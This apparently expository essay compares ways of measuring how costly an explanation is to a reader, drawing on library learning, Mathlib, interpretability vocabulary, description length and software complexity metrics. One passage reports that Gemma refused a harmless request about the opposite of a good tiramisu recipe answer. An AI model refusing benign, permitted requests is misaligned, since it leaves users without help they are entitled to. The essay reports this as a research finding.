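Adding a function to a library shortens the programs that use it but gives more options at each step. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of finding a program as breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each point. With 10 functions, there are 10³² possible programs of 32 calls, and a simple code takes 3.3 bits per call, or 106 bits in total. If a library of 30 functions shortens the program to 5 calls, there are about 24 million possibilities, and the code takes 4.9 bits per call, or about 25 bits in total. So the naming cost u is not quite constant, because each function added to a library slightly increases the number of bits needed to name the others. The same may be true of people, who have to remember which of many similar terms they need.

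Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, apply this approach to ordinary Python code. They measure length by how well a language model predicts the text, so conventional code takes few bits and strange code takes many. In effect, they measure length relative to the library of a reader who has seen a great deal of code. They don't just look for the shortest code, because code squeezed into as few characters as possible is notoriously unreadable. On programming-contest solutions, their system reduced the code to 66% of its original length in tokens (words or parts of words) and to 53% in bits, so the code became more predictable as well as shorter. However, the programs used 38% of the new functions only once. By the break-even rule, a function with one use doesn't save enough length to make up for its definition, although it might still make the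 code better organised.

A system can also build a library that it hardly uses. LEGO-Prover uses a language model to prove theorems and saves lemmas (intermediate results) for later proofs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found in its logs that it had saved over 20,000 lemmas. Only about 6% were available in the final step of a successful proof, and exactly one appeared in two solutions. On a sample of problems, a version that couldn't share lemmas between problems did about as well. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), suggests that the lemmas were too specific to reuse. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a more recent system that merges similar lemmas and discards others, and does better on later theorems as a result. When an author or a system defines a concept, n is a forecast of how often it will be used, and for LEGO-Prover's lemmas that forecast was almost always too high.

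### How far definitions shorten mathematics

Mathematicians have been building their library of concepts for thousands of years. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) begins with the names for powers of ten. Writing 999 as a tally takes 999 marks. With a symbol for ten and another for a hundred, it takes 27 (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). Each further name makes numbers ten times as large manageable, so a few names are enough to write very large numbers.

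To see whether the rest of mathematics works like this, they analysed Mathlib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They compared each item's length as written with its length after replacing every name with its definition until only basic symbols remain. Items at every level of the library are typically between 50 and 120 tokens long as written. Their expanded length roughly doubles with each of the library's about 300 layers of definitions, and the longest item expands to around 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

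This number is larger than the real saving to a reader, because a repeated piece is counted in full every time it occurs. Even so, nobody could read most of modern mathematics without definitions. Aksenov and colleagues also note that people have limited memory for new concepts, so mathematicians have to choose definitions useful enough to be worth remembering.

The picture is quite different inside a single proof, where authors also name intermediate steps. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, applies the break-even rule to these steps. A step of size b with n uses shortens the proof when

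(n − 1)·b > n + 1

which is the rule above with a naming cost of 1 and a definition cost of b + 1. A step with only one use can never satisfy it, yet 74% of the named steps in Mathlib's proofs have exactly one use. People evidently name steps to organise an argument as well as to shorten it, which makes sense if a name lets readers put a finished part of the proof out of their minds.

Aryal also compared Mathlib with a sample of proofs written by OpenAI's systems. Among proofs of at least ten steps, 40% of OpenAI's were longer with their named steps than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. OpenAI's systems also achieved only 31% of the shortening that was possible by naming repeated pieces, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Without proofs that call on automated tools, which generate a lot of repetitive text, the figures are 55% and 86%.

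The difference may owe more to Mathlib's contributors revising proofs so that other people can build on them than to those contributors being human. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured how much of each library's text is in results that the rest of the library uses exactly once. The share was 31% in Mathlib, between 37% and 61% in four AI-written libraries, and 36% and 43% in two other human-written libraries, so the human and AI ranges overlap. The paper also found that when Mathlib's contributors wrote proofs as one-off exercises, they proved about four times as many intermediate facts on the spot as in Mathlib's main proofs, much like the AI-written libraries. People seem to put effort into reusable concepts when they expect somebody to reuse them.

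### New words for what networks represent

Trained networks may rely on concepts that humans don't have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for these concepts, because familiar words can mislead. For example, researchers named one unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. With a new word, readers would be less likely to assume that it does.

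They answer the objection that existing words are enough by arguing that new words are more concise. A long description might capture any machine concept, but one could also replace the word "house", and English would be much worse without that word. People can also combine a short word with others, as in "houseboat". The best new words would be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative, and words that nobody needs would fall out of use. In terms of the break-even rule, b is large for machine concepts, u is small, and n will be large for any word that survives.

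This leaves out d, the effort of learning the word. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that they can learn only concepts close enough to what they already know. They describe a study in which four chess grandmasters learnt new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. But all four had won world championship titles, so they already knew roughly as many chess concepts as anyone does.

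In their own experiments, they teach new words to a language model, Gemma, instead of to people. They add a word to Gemma's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One such word stands for varied answers. Without it, when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma was so likely to choose 5 or 7 that even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. With it, the guesses were much more varied.

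Another word stands for answers that Gemma itself scores highly. When asked for the opposite of such an answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which fits the low scores it gave refusals. A researcher can learn something about the model this way. But nobody tested whether people who had studied the word could predict Gemma's scores better than people given an ordinary description.

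A human reader could need considerable time to learn new concepts. Suppose a reader takes ten minutes to learn a machine concept, and each use of its name then saves five seconds. The reader recovers the ten minutes after 120 uses. A vocabulary of 1,000 such words would take almost 170 hours to learn. This might be worthwhile for a researcher who works on the same model every day, but not for an official who has to check a single decision. If the next model uses different concepts, some of the words may become useless before they have saved as much time as they took to learn.

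Even for the parity network, an explanation's word count can leave out the work of learning its terms. Engineers call the pattern in which the network's hidden units fire a thermometer code, because the ones fill up from the bottom. Mathematicians call an expression such as h1 − h2 + h3 an alternating sum. A specialist could therefore describe the network in 7 words, as the "alternating sum of the count's thermometer code", but defining the two terms takes about 20 more. Judged by the 7 words alone, this explanation would look simpler than "count the ones and say whether the count is odd."

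## Is there one cost, or one for each reader and task?

The thermometer-code description of the parity network is short for a specialist but not for most other people. Differences like this lead to a general objection that an explanation has no single cost to people, because the cost changes with the reader, the task and the notation. Even one reader can use less memory by taking more time, and there is no set rate for converting items in memory into seconds.

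The premises are mostly true, but each of them shows less than the objection needs.

### Readers, tasks and notations

People differ in what they find simple. In *LT^2C^2*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) tried to write down the language in which people compress short sequences. The language has two instructions, one to print a digit and one to repeat something a number of times. The sequence 1001001001 becomes "print 1, then repeat 001 three times", which has a size of 3.8 in this language, compared with 10 for printing every digit. The researchers asked 38 people with a background in programming to press the left and right arrow keys at random, in blocks of 120 presses. They then tried to predict each press by finding the continuation that would be easiest to compress.

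With the same settings for everyone, the predictions of key presses were right 56.16% of the time. With settings fitted to each person, they were right 58.14% of the time, and the best settings varied widely. Guessing would be right half the time, so the shared settings gave about three quarters of the individual settings' advantage over guessing. The accuracy of the individual fits may be slightly inflated, because the researchers fitted them to the first 80 presses of a block and tested them on the last 80, so half of the test presses had been used in the fit. This overlap probably made little difference, because the same procedure gained nothing on computer-generated random sequences. Pressing keys is very different from reading an explanation, but the result suggests that people can differ measurably and still have a lot in common.

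The cost of an explanation can vary with the reader and the task and still be well defined, as long as we specify both. The time a journey takes likewise depends on the vehicle, so we say which vehicle we mean. In the COGAM study, people remembered displays better when they had fewer chunks, but made larger errors when using those displays to work out price changes. A single cost covering both tasks would hide this difference, which a designer needs to know about.

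Notation is harder to handle, because two texts can give the same account of a network in different symbols. The simplest answer is to let E in cost(E, R, T) stand for the text, including its notation. If we want the cost of the account itself, we can define it as the lowest cost of any text that states it, for a given reader and task. Nobody can search through every possible text, so in practice we only know the cost of the best wording found so far. Recoding the parity table's outputs as PQQP, for instance, made them much easier to remember, but someone may find a better code.

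### Trading memory for time

Account B shows how a reader can trade memory for time. With B on the page, a reader who counts the ones only once takes 16 steps and holds at most three items in memory. A reader who recounts them for each hidden unit takes 41 steps but holds at most two items, because they can forget the count after every comparison. Neither pair of numbers is a better measure of the cost of B.

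When people can choose how much to hold in memory, they seem to hold surprisingly little. In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 60 people copy patterns of six tilted bars on a screen. The pattern disappeared whenever they moved the cursor to the area where they were building the copy, but they could look back as often as they liked. They placed an average of 1.409 bars per look when the pattern was five squares away and 1.578 when it was eight squares away. People who did better on a separate test of memory capacity did not place more bars per look at either distance.

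*Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes the same tendency more generally. People rely more on their own memory when external storage becomes harder to use, although their goals and their dislike of mental effort also affect the choice. Memorising also takes time. *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* describes a copying task in which people had to move around to see the model again. They studied the model for longer when they memorised more features, and the time increased steeply from three features to four.

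So a trade-off gives us a curve instead of a single number. Let

T(m) = the fewest steps in which a reader can apply the explanation while holding at most m items

For account B on the page, T(2) = 41 and T(3) = 16, and memory beyond m = 3 doesn't help. This curve is as well defined as the step count. To pick one point on it, we can set m to a comfortable level, such as three, or observe which point readers choose. The copying experiments suggest that readers would often choose a lower m.

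### The price of an item in memory

To compare points on the curve, we need an exchange rate between items held and steps taken. Suppose that holding one more item is as much trouble as taking λ more steps. Counting afresh in account B is then worthwhile if 41 + 2λ < 16 + 3λ, that is, if λ > 25. We can't determine from account B whether λ is that large.

Psychologists have measured something close to λ. In the n-back task, people see a series of letters and respond when a letter matches the one n places earlier, so a higher n means more letters to keep in mind. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) offered people a choice between $2 for a harder level and $1 for the easiest one, then adjusted the smaller amount until the two offers were equally attractive. If someone finds them equal at $1.20, the extra load costs them 80 cents. For a person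 who values their time at $12 an hour, the extra load is as bad as four more minutes of work. The price depended on the load and the size of the reward, and varied with people's age and how much they engage in demanding thought.

This method assumes that everyone prefers the easiest level. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (Zerna, Scheffel et al., 2023) dropped that assumption by first asking people which of two levels they would choose for the same pay. Many of the 116 participants preferred a harder level, so the extra load had a negative price for them. The researchers didn't pay out the amounts on offer, which may have made harder levels more appealing. Even so, the price of extra memory load evidently depends on the person, and may not have the same sign for everyone.

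A taste for challenge probably matters less to someone who is reading an explanation because they need an answer. For this reader, we can convert memory load into time through its effect on performance. Suppose one way of using an explanation takes 40 seconds but overloads the reader, who gets the right answer in half of attempts, and another takes 60 seconds and works in 90% of attempts. If the reader notices mistakes and starts again, the average time to a right answer is 40 / 0.5 = 80 seconds for the first way and 60 / 0.9 ≈ 67 seconds for the second. If mistakes go unnoticed, the exchange rate between memory and time depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in that task. We therefore can't set the exchange rate from the explanation alone, but we often can once we know the reader's purpose.

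### Bits need a reader too

Description length seems to avoid these problems because of a result called the invariance theorem. Let K_L(x) be the length of the shortest program in language L that prints the string x. For any two general-purpose programming languages, L1 and L2, there is a constant c such that

|K_L1(x) − K_L2(x)| ≤ c for every string x

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in L1 that can run any L2 program. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest L2 program for x gives an L1 program for x that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. An interpreter for L1 written in L2 gives the bound in the other direction. The proof works only if each language can accept the other's programs unchanged. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that can run every program but requires it to be written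 as a long row of ones. No constant bounds the difference between the shortest program lengths on this machine and on an ordinary one.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of c. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 estimate that reasonable choices of language would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Kolmogorov thought this was precise enough to define the complexity of *War and Peace*. But the four accounts of the parity network are only 64 to 376 bits long, so c could exceed the length of any of them.

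Changing the language can change each length by up to c, so the ranking of two lengths is guaranteed to stay the same only if they differ by more than 2c. If c is 300 bits, they must differ by more than 600. C and D differ by only 96 bits, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether C is really longer than D. We can still conclude that parity on 20 inputs is simpler than a typical random table of the same size, because the table takes about a million bits in any reasonable language and parity takes a few hundred.

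Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that a language can be designed to reverse the order of any two strings by complexity, because its designer can give one of them a very short instruction. They hoped that natural choices of language would agree on the order. To test this, they ran 4,096 small Turing machines and 256 cellular automata and counted how often they produced each string of three binary digits. After they grouped each string with its mirror image and its negative, both kinds of machine produced the groups in the same order of frequency. But there are only three groups, and two unrelated orders of three would match one time in six.

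Another approach weights each computer by how easily other computers emulate it. Müller proved in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that no stable set of weights exists for all computers, and suggested that any other attempt to remove the constant must fail too.

The theorem is even less useful in practice, because nobody can compute K. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the consequences for a prediction method that favours short programs. Simplicity depends on which operations are basic in the chosen language. Predictors based on different languages come to agree with enough data, but nobody can compute them, and the computable approximations don't always agree. Likewise, anyone who scores an actual explanation in bits has chosen a code, and with it a reader who can decode it. A count of bits therefore depends on a reader as much as a count of steps or chunks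 does. The advantage of bits is a guarantee that applies to long descriptions and large differences.

No similar guarantee is known for people. The nearest thing to an interpreter would be a course of lessons that gives one reader another reader's library. The lessons take a one-off effort, much like c. But afterwards one reader may still take twice as long as the other over each step, so the gap between them grows with the length of the explanation. A reader who hasn't fully learnt the new terms also has to translate them at every use, which adds steps. That reader must hold the translation in mind along with everything else, whereas an interpreter on an idealised computer has unlimited memory.

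Even for computers, the guarantee weakens when time matters. According to *Algorithmic statistics*, one reason researchers have studied time-limited description length less is that they must first decide which machine's steps to count. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), a good universal machine needs programs at most c bits longer than another machine's, but it may need c·t·log t steps where the other takes t. With logarithms to base 2, 6 steps on the other machine could become about 15.5c steps on the universal one. So unless c is very close to 1, the guarantee can't separate account C, at 6 steps, from account B, at 16.

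Other properties of descriptions may not carry over from one machine to another at all. *Reconfiguration of Time-Bounded Descriptions* (Myrisiotis, 2026) considers all the programs of a certain length that print a given string by a certain deadline, and links any two that differ in a single bit. On one universal machine, the programs for every sufficiently long string form a single connected network. On another, no two of them are linked, although the shortest programs on the two machines have about the same length. If a reader's effort depends on more than the length of the shortest description, we shouldn't expect the invariance theorem to cover it.

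### Naming the reader

One response to the objection is to choose a reference reader, a library and a task, and report every cost relative to them, just as description length is relative to a machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and that a scheme is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. Similarly, people can probably agree more easily on a list of concepts and operations, such as those most people learn at school, than on what a typical mind is like.

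For the parity network, the reference reader is an adult who knows what an odd number is and can read simple algebra. The task is to predict the output for the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Only operations count as steps, and a reader of B adds up the inputs just once. B's hidden units, h1 to h6, count as one new concept because the reader has to learn what h_k means.

| Account | Bits | Peak load on the page | Peak load from memory | Steps | New concepts |
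|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | 64 | 1 | 65 | 45 | 0 |
| B (hidden units) | 320 | 3 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| C (count, then odd or even) | 376 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D (flip at every one) | 280 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

If we count an item in memory as λ steps and a new concept as μ steps, we can add up the reader's costs. On the page, A costs 45 + λ, B costs 16 + 3λ + μ, and C and D both cost 6 + λ. C and D have lower costs than A and B for any positive λ and μ. Only the order of A and B depends on the values, with B lower if 2λ + μ is less than 29. For instance, if λ is 5 and μ is 10, A costs 50, B costs 41, and C and D cost 11 each. From memory, D has the lowest cost and C the next lowest, again for any positive λ and μ.

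These results depend on the reader. For someone who doesn't know what an odd number is, C contains a new concept, and D becomes the account with the lowest cost. For a reader practised enough to find any row of a table in one step, the table has the lowest cost. A careful researcher would report the costs for several reference readers and say which comparisons hold for all of them.

### Separating the structure from the reader's part

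Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost into a part that anyone can compute from the model and a part that depends on the reader. They represent a network as a wiring diagram in which each box carries out some function, and an explanation describes the boxes in terms that people understand. Its cost is

L = L_rep + L_int

The structural part, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the function in each box. The interpretive part, L_int, is the number of bits needed to connect these functions with human concepts, and it increases with the gap between what the boxes do and what the reader already understands.

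Gauderis and colleagues treat faithfulness as a requirement instead of adding it to the sum. The description of each box must be good enough to reconstruct its function to within a chosen tolerance, and among the explanations that meet this requirement, they look for the one that requires the least effort. This avoids having to decide how many bits of error are worth one bit of effort, but someone still has to choose the tolerance.

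Their example is a network that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. As a single box, the network takes 2,096 bits. Divided into three boxes, with the animal and colour parts sharing an intermediate result, it takes 1,824. Removing the connection that carries this result to the colour part reduces the total to 1,744.

Such compression might produce boxes that are harder to understand. The parsimony criterion says that the total cost does not rise if and only if

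decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int

In the last step of the example, the structural part falls by 80 bits, so the change is worthwhile unless it makes the boxes more than 80 bits harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues say the change doesn't make them any harder to interpret, because it separates colour from animal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers.

They also prove that compression always meets the criterion if the code ranks structures in the same order as readers do, so that a shorter structure is never harder to interpret. But to choose such a code, we would already have to know what readers find easy, or trust the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network. L is also only an upper limit on the length of the finished explanation, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make the explanation shorter.

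We can apply the same code to the parity network. As built, it has 48 weights and thresholds, two boxes and three wires, which take 464 bits. Account B with a single addition, where one box adds up the inputs and all six hidden units share the sum, has 18 numbers and takes 256 bits. Account C replaces the thresholds and alternating signs with one box that outputs whether the count is odd. The count has seven possible values, so this box takes 7 bits, and the total is 135 bits. Account A is a single box containing 64 outputs and takes 112 bits in total. We exclude account D because no part of the network does what its six flips do.

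C is therefore better than B unless the reader finds "is the count odd?" more than 121 bits harder to interpret than the thresholds and signs, which must be true of very few readers. A's structure takes 23 fewer bits than C's, so which of these two is better depends on how hard the reader finds a bare table to interpret. With seven inputs, A loses this advantage, because its structure takes 176 bits and C's takes 144.

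The division lets researchers compare structures now, without waiting for psychologists to measure the interpretive part. But neither part includes the reader's steps or peak load. Gauderis and colleagues admit that standard complexity "assumes unbounded computational capacity, poorly modelling humans", and suggest epiplexity, which limits the observer's time, as an alternative. In a short summary for a workshop on computational creativity, they ask whether what counts as interpretable depends on the observer's computing capacity. If it does, even the structural part would have to be measured for a particular reader.

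### Ranking without a single number

We could also compare explanations without adding their costs together, ranking one above another only if its cost is no higher on any dimension and lower on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. We don't have to choose weights for the dimensions, because a dominant explanation has the lower total under any positive weights, but many pairs of explanations are left unranked.

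If the reference reader can see the page and only peak load, steps and new concepts count, C and D tie, and both dominate A and B. These comparisons also held at every exchange rate. A and B remain unranked because A takes more steps, while B has a higher peak load and a new concept. A researcher who wants a full ranking therefore needs to measure the exchange rates only well enough to rank A against B.

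If we add bits as a fourth dimension, D now dominates C as well as B, because it is shorter. But C no longer dominates B, and nothing dominates the table, since it has the fewest bits. Each extra dimension gives a poor explanation another way to avoid being dominated, so it makes sense to include only those that matter to the reader. Someone who already has the explanation on the page has little reason to care how many bits it takes to store.

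Dominance still depends on the reader, but we can extend it to a group by requiring that one explanation dominates another for every member. One such group is the reference reader, the reader who doesn't know about odd numbers and the reader with practised routines, all with the account in view. If we leave out bits, C and D each dominate B for all three readers, but none of the other four comparisons holds for all of them. These results apply to predicting the intact network's output. Only B is useful for predicting the effect of forcing h4 to 0.

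## Can the cost be measured?

The costs above come from counting items, steps and concepts on paper. To check them against readers' actual effort, researchers need to measure that effort, but every available method is also affected by things other than the explanation.

### Instruments for mental effort

Response time is the easiest measure to record. It includes everything a person does between seeing a question and answering it, so it rises with slow reading, an unfamiliar interface or distraction. It also depends on how careful the person chooses to be, because most people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Researchers can limit this effect by asking participants to put accuracy before speed, as Lage and colleagues did.

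Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. On a yes-or-no question, someone who has understood nothing will still be right half the time. Accuracy is also of little use when nearly everyone gets a task right, since some people may have found it easy while others worked hard.

Researchers can also ask people how hard they worked. In the best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) from the 1980s, people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is the average rating, sometimes weighted by how much each scale matters to the person. Ratings depend on what people compare the task with and how well they think they did. Someone may also find an explanation easy because they have misunderstood it. In the COGAM study, people gave similar effort ratings to displays that took them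 different amounts of time to read.

A second task measures the capacity that the main task leaves unused. For example, people might read an explanation and press a key whenever they hear a tone. Slower key presses suggest the explanation takes up more of their attention. But people can divide their attention as they like. The second task may also make the explanation harder to follow, just as the added sums shortened people's memory spans in the experiment by Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan.

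Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, and a camera can record this without interrupting the reader. But pupils also react to excitement and surprise, and much more strongly to light. A dense table and a short sentence differ in brightness on a screen, so researchers must correct for this before comparing the effort each one takes to read.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity with a delay of a few seconds. The person has to lie still in a scanner, so studies tend to be small and the texts short. *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which 17 people tried to understand short pieces of code and, for comparison, looked for syntax errors. Understanding the code activated five brain regions related to working memory, attention and language. This supports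 the idea that readers of code rely on working memory, but nobody can convert such activity into a number of chunks held in working memory.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI, but researchers have to filter out signals from blinks and muscle movements. Some studies record eye movements at the same time. *CogAdapt* (2026) notes that this helps connect overall effort with the code a person is looking at.

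Whichever instrument they use, researchers can validate a cost only by calculating it before anyone reads the explanation, then checking whether it predicts how readers do, with new readers and new explanations. The COGAM formula's fit to reading times does not validate it, because the researchers used those same times to set its weights. A useful cost should also predict better than a simpler measure, such as word count.

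### One function under three metrics

Software engineers have been trying to do this for about fifty years. Professional developers spend more than half their time on understanding programs, according to Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. A program is also much like an explanation of a network, since a reader can follow it step by step to predict an output. Account D of the parity network, for example, looks like this in Python, where x is the list of inputs:

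```
odd = 0
for b in x:
    if b == 1:
        odd = 1 - odd
return odd
```

Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity (1976) is the number of independent paths through a program. If we draw the function as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows, it equals

E − N + 2

or, more simply, the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. This function makes two kinds of decision, whether any inputs are left and whether the current input is 1, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. McCabe's number indicates how many cases a tester has to cover, but programmers also use it as a guide to how hard code is to understand.

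Maurice Halstead's effort measure (1977) counts symbols instead of paths. Let n₁ be the number of different operators, such as "=" and "if", and n₂ the number of different operands, such as "odd" and "1". Let N₁ and N₂ be the total numbers of each, including repeats. Then

effort = (n₁ / 2) · (N₂ / n₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂)

The last two factors give the program's length in bits when every symbol is encoded with the same number of bits. The first two are meant to represent difficulty, which rises as the program uses more distinct operators and reuses its operands more often. If we leave out brackets and colons and treat "for … in" as one operator, the function has n₁ = 6, n₂ = 5, N₁ = 7 and N₂ = 10. Its length is 17 · log₂ 11 ≈ 58.8 bits, its difficulty is 3 · 2 = 6, and its effort is about 353.

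The software company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. The metric ignores shorthand, adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and adds another 1 for each level of nesting around that break. In our function, the loop adds 1 and the condition inside it adds 2, for a total of 3.

Accounts B and C are even shorter in Python. C is "return sum(x) % 2", which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 2. B stores the sum and then adds and subtracts the results of six comparisons.

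| Account | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead effort | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (hidden units) | 1 | 560 | 0 |
| C (count, then odd or even) | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| D (flip at every one) | 3 | 353 | 3 |

Cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity give B and C the same score because neither contains a branch, and they rank D as the hardest of the three. Halstead's measure puts C well ahead of B, as the step count does. Account A can get almost any score. Written as a "switch" statement with 64 cases, it has a cyclomatic complexity of 65 but a Cognitive Complexity of 1, because Cognitive Complexity counts the whole statement as a single break in the flow.

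All three metrics are computed from the code's text alone and don't count how often each line runs. *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference for Assessing Software Programmers' Cognitive Load?* (2021) points out that complexity metrics differ considerably from people's impressions when code is recursive (a function calls itself). Such code is usually short, and the difficulty is in following what happens when it runs.

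### Testing Cognitive Complexity on earlier experiments

Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested Cognitive Complexity on data that other researchers had collected. From 7,068 search results, they found ten studies with usable code and measurements, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. None of these studies was about Cognitive Complexity, which makes this a fairly good test of a cost fixed in advance. For each study, they averaged people's results on each piece of code and correlated the averages with the metric, then combined the correlations across studies. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

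| What the studies measured | Studies | Pieces of code | Range of correlations | Combined correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Ratings of how understandable the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Brain activity (fMRI) | 1 | 12 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.00 |

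The correlation of 0.54 with average time is encouraging, because in an earlier experiment by Simone Scalabrino and others, only one of 121 metrics correlated even weakly with time, at 0.11. But it accounts for only about 29% of the variation in average times, and some of that may be due to length, since longer functions tend to contain more branches and also take longer to read. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of length from that of branching.

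Cognitive Complexity says almost nothing about whether people will get the right answer. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for difficult code by spending more time on it. This is plausible, though it doesn't explain why the correlation was strongly positive in one study and strongly negative in another. The combined score doesn't settle the matter either. It is

(time / longest time) · (1 − correctness / highest correctness)

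so the piece of code with the most correct answers scores zero however long people took over it.

The type of question may matter too. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of programming exams in which several metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, correlated with students' marks for working out a program's output by hand. The same metrics did not correlate significantly with marks for explaining in plain English what a program does. If this holds more widely, such metrics measure the effort of following a program's steps better than the effort of understanding their purpose.

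Almost all the code in the ten studies was simple. SonarSource's tools flag functions that score above 15, but only two studies included such functions, so there is little evidence about high scores. Researchers already rely on them, however. *GazeCopilot* (2025), an experiment on AI coding assistants, treated three programs as similarly difficult because they scored 50, 36 and 40.

### Watching programmers' brains and eyes

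*NRevisit* (Hao, Durães and colleagues, 2025) compared the metrics with EEG recordings of 35 programmers, who each read four Java programs. The study calculated mental load from the strength of slow brain waves relative to faster ones, and compared it with the load from reading a fairy tale.

| Program | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead effort | Cognitive Complexity | EEG load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
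| Checking for palindromes | 26 | 5 | 20,036 | 6 | 22.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 27 | 7 | 29,140 | 12 | 28.5 |
| Sorting a list | 49 | 8 | 84,544 | 12 | 50.4 |
| Game of Life | 35 | 9 | 128,664 | 17 | 44.5 |

All three metrics rank the Game of Life as the hardest program, but sorting produced the highest load among experts, less experienced professionals and students. Counting lines ranks all the programs correctly. This may be because the researchers added up the load over every look at the code, so a program that takes longer to read can build up a higher total.

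One proposed measure counts how often a programmer's gaze returns to each region of the code. One version of this count had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the EEG load. However, both the count and the EEG load grow each time someone looks at a region again, so part of the correlation comes from how the two are calculated. Researchers can count these returns only after someone has read the code, so the count is another way to measure effort and can't give the cost in advance.

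Hao and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicted the load of programmers whose data they had set aside. In their best type of statistical model, the three metrics explained between 73% and 75% of the variation on average, almost as much as the gaze count, which requires watching the reader and explained 77%. But these programmers read the same four programs as everyone else, so the test didn't show how well the measures predict load on new programs.

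The average load for the Game of Life was much lower for experts (29.9) than for students (47.4), though there were only four experts. A metric computed from the code is the same for both groups, and *GazePrinter* (2026) notes that it also stays the same when a programmer's goal changes.

The fMRI evidence is mixed. Muñoz Barón and colleagues could use only one imaging study, which had 16 students and 12 pieces of code. In that study, higher Halstead scores went with signs of greater concentration, while higher cyclomatic complexity went with signs of less concentration. The study was too small to show which metric is better.

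Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues call the relationship between complexity metrics and human behaviour weak "at best" in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026). Wyrich had also worked on the 2020 validation, which was more hopeful. The team instead used a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, which predicted people's answers better than its base model did in seven of nine program comprehension studies.

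### When outcomes disagree

Even a cost that predicted one outcome perfectly could be a poor guide to another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

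and the other version used six more features.

The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its calculation either visible or hidden, and a fifth group had no model. The groups with a model all saw the same apartments and, for all but one apartment, the same rounded predictions. For each of 12 test apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

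People who could see the two-feature model's calculation were best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). We would expect this from a step count, since the two-feature model takes 4 operations and the eight-feature model takes 16. But these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its calculation hidden (p = 0.5), even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

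The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because its formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, gave the same results.

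In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before they heard about the model. This time, seeing the calculation made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers to notice how odd the apartment was. Or people who could predict the model's price may have become attached to it.

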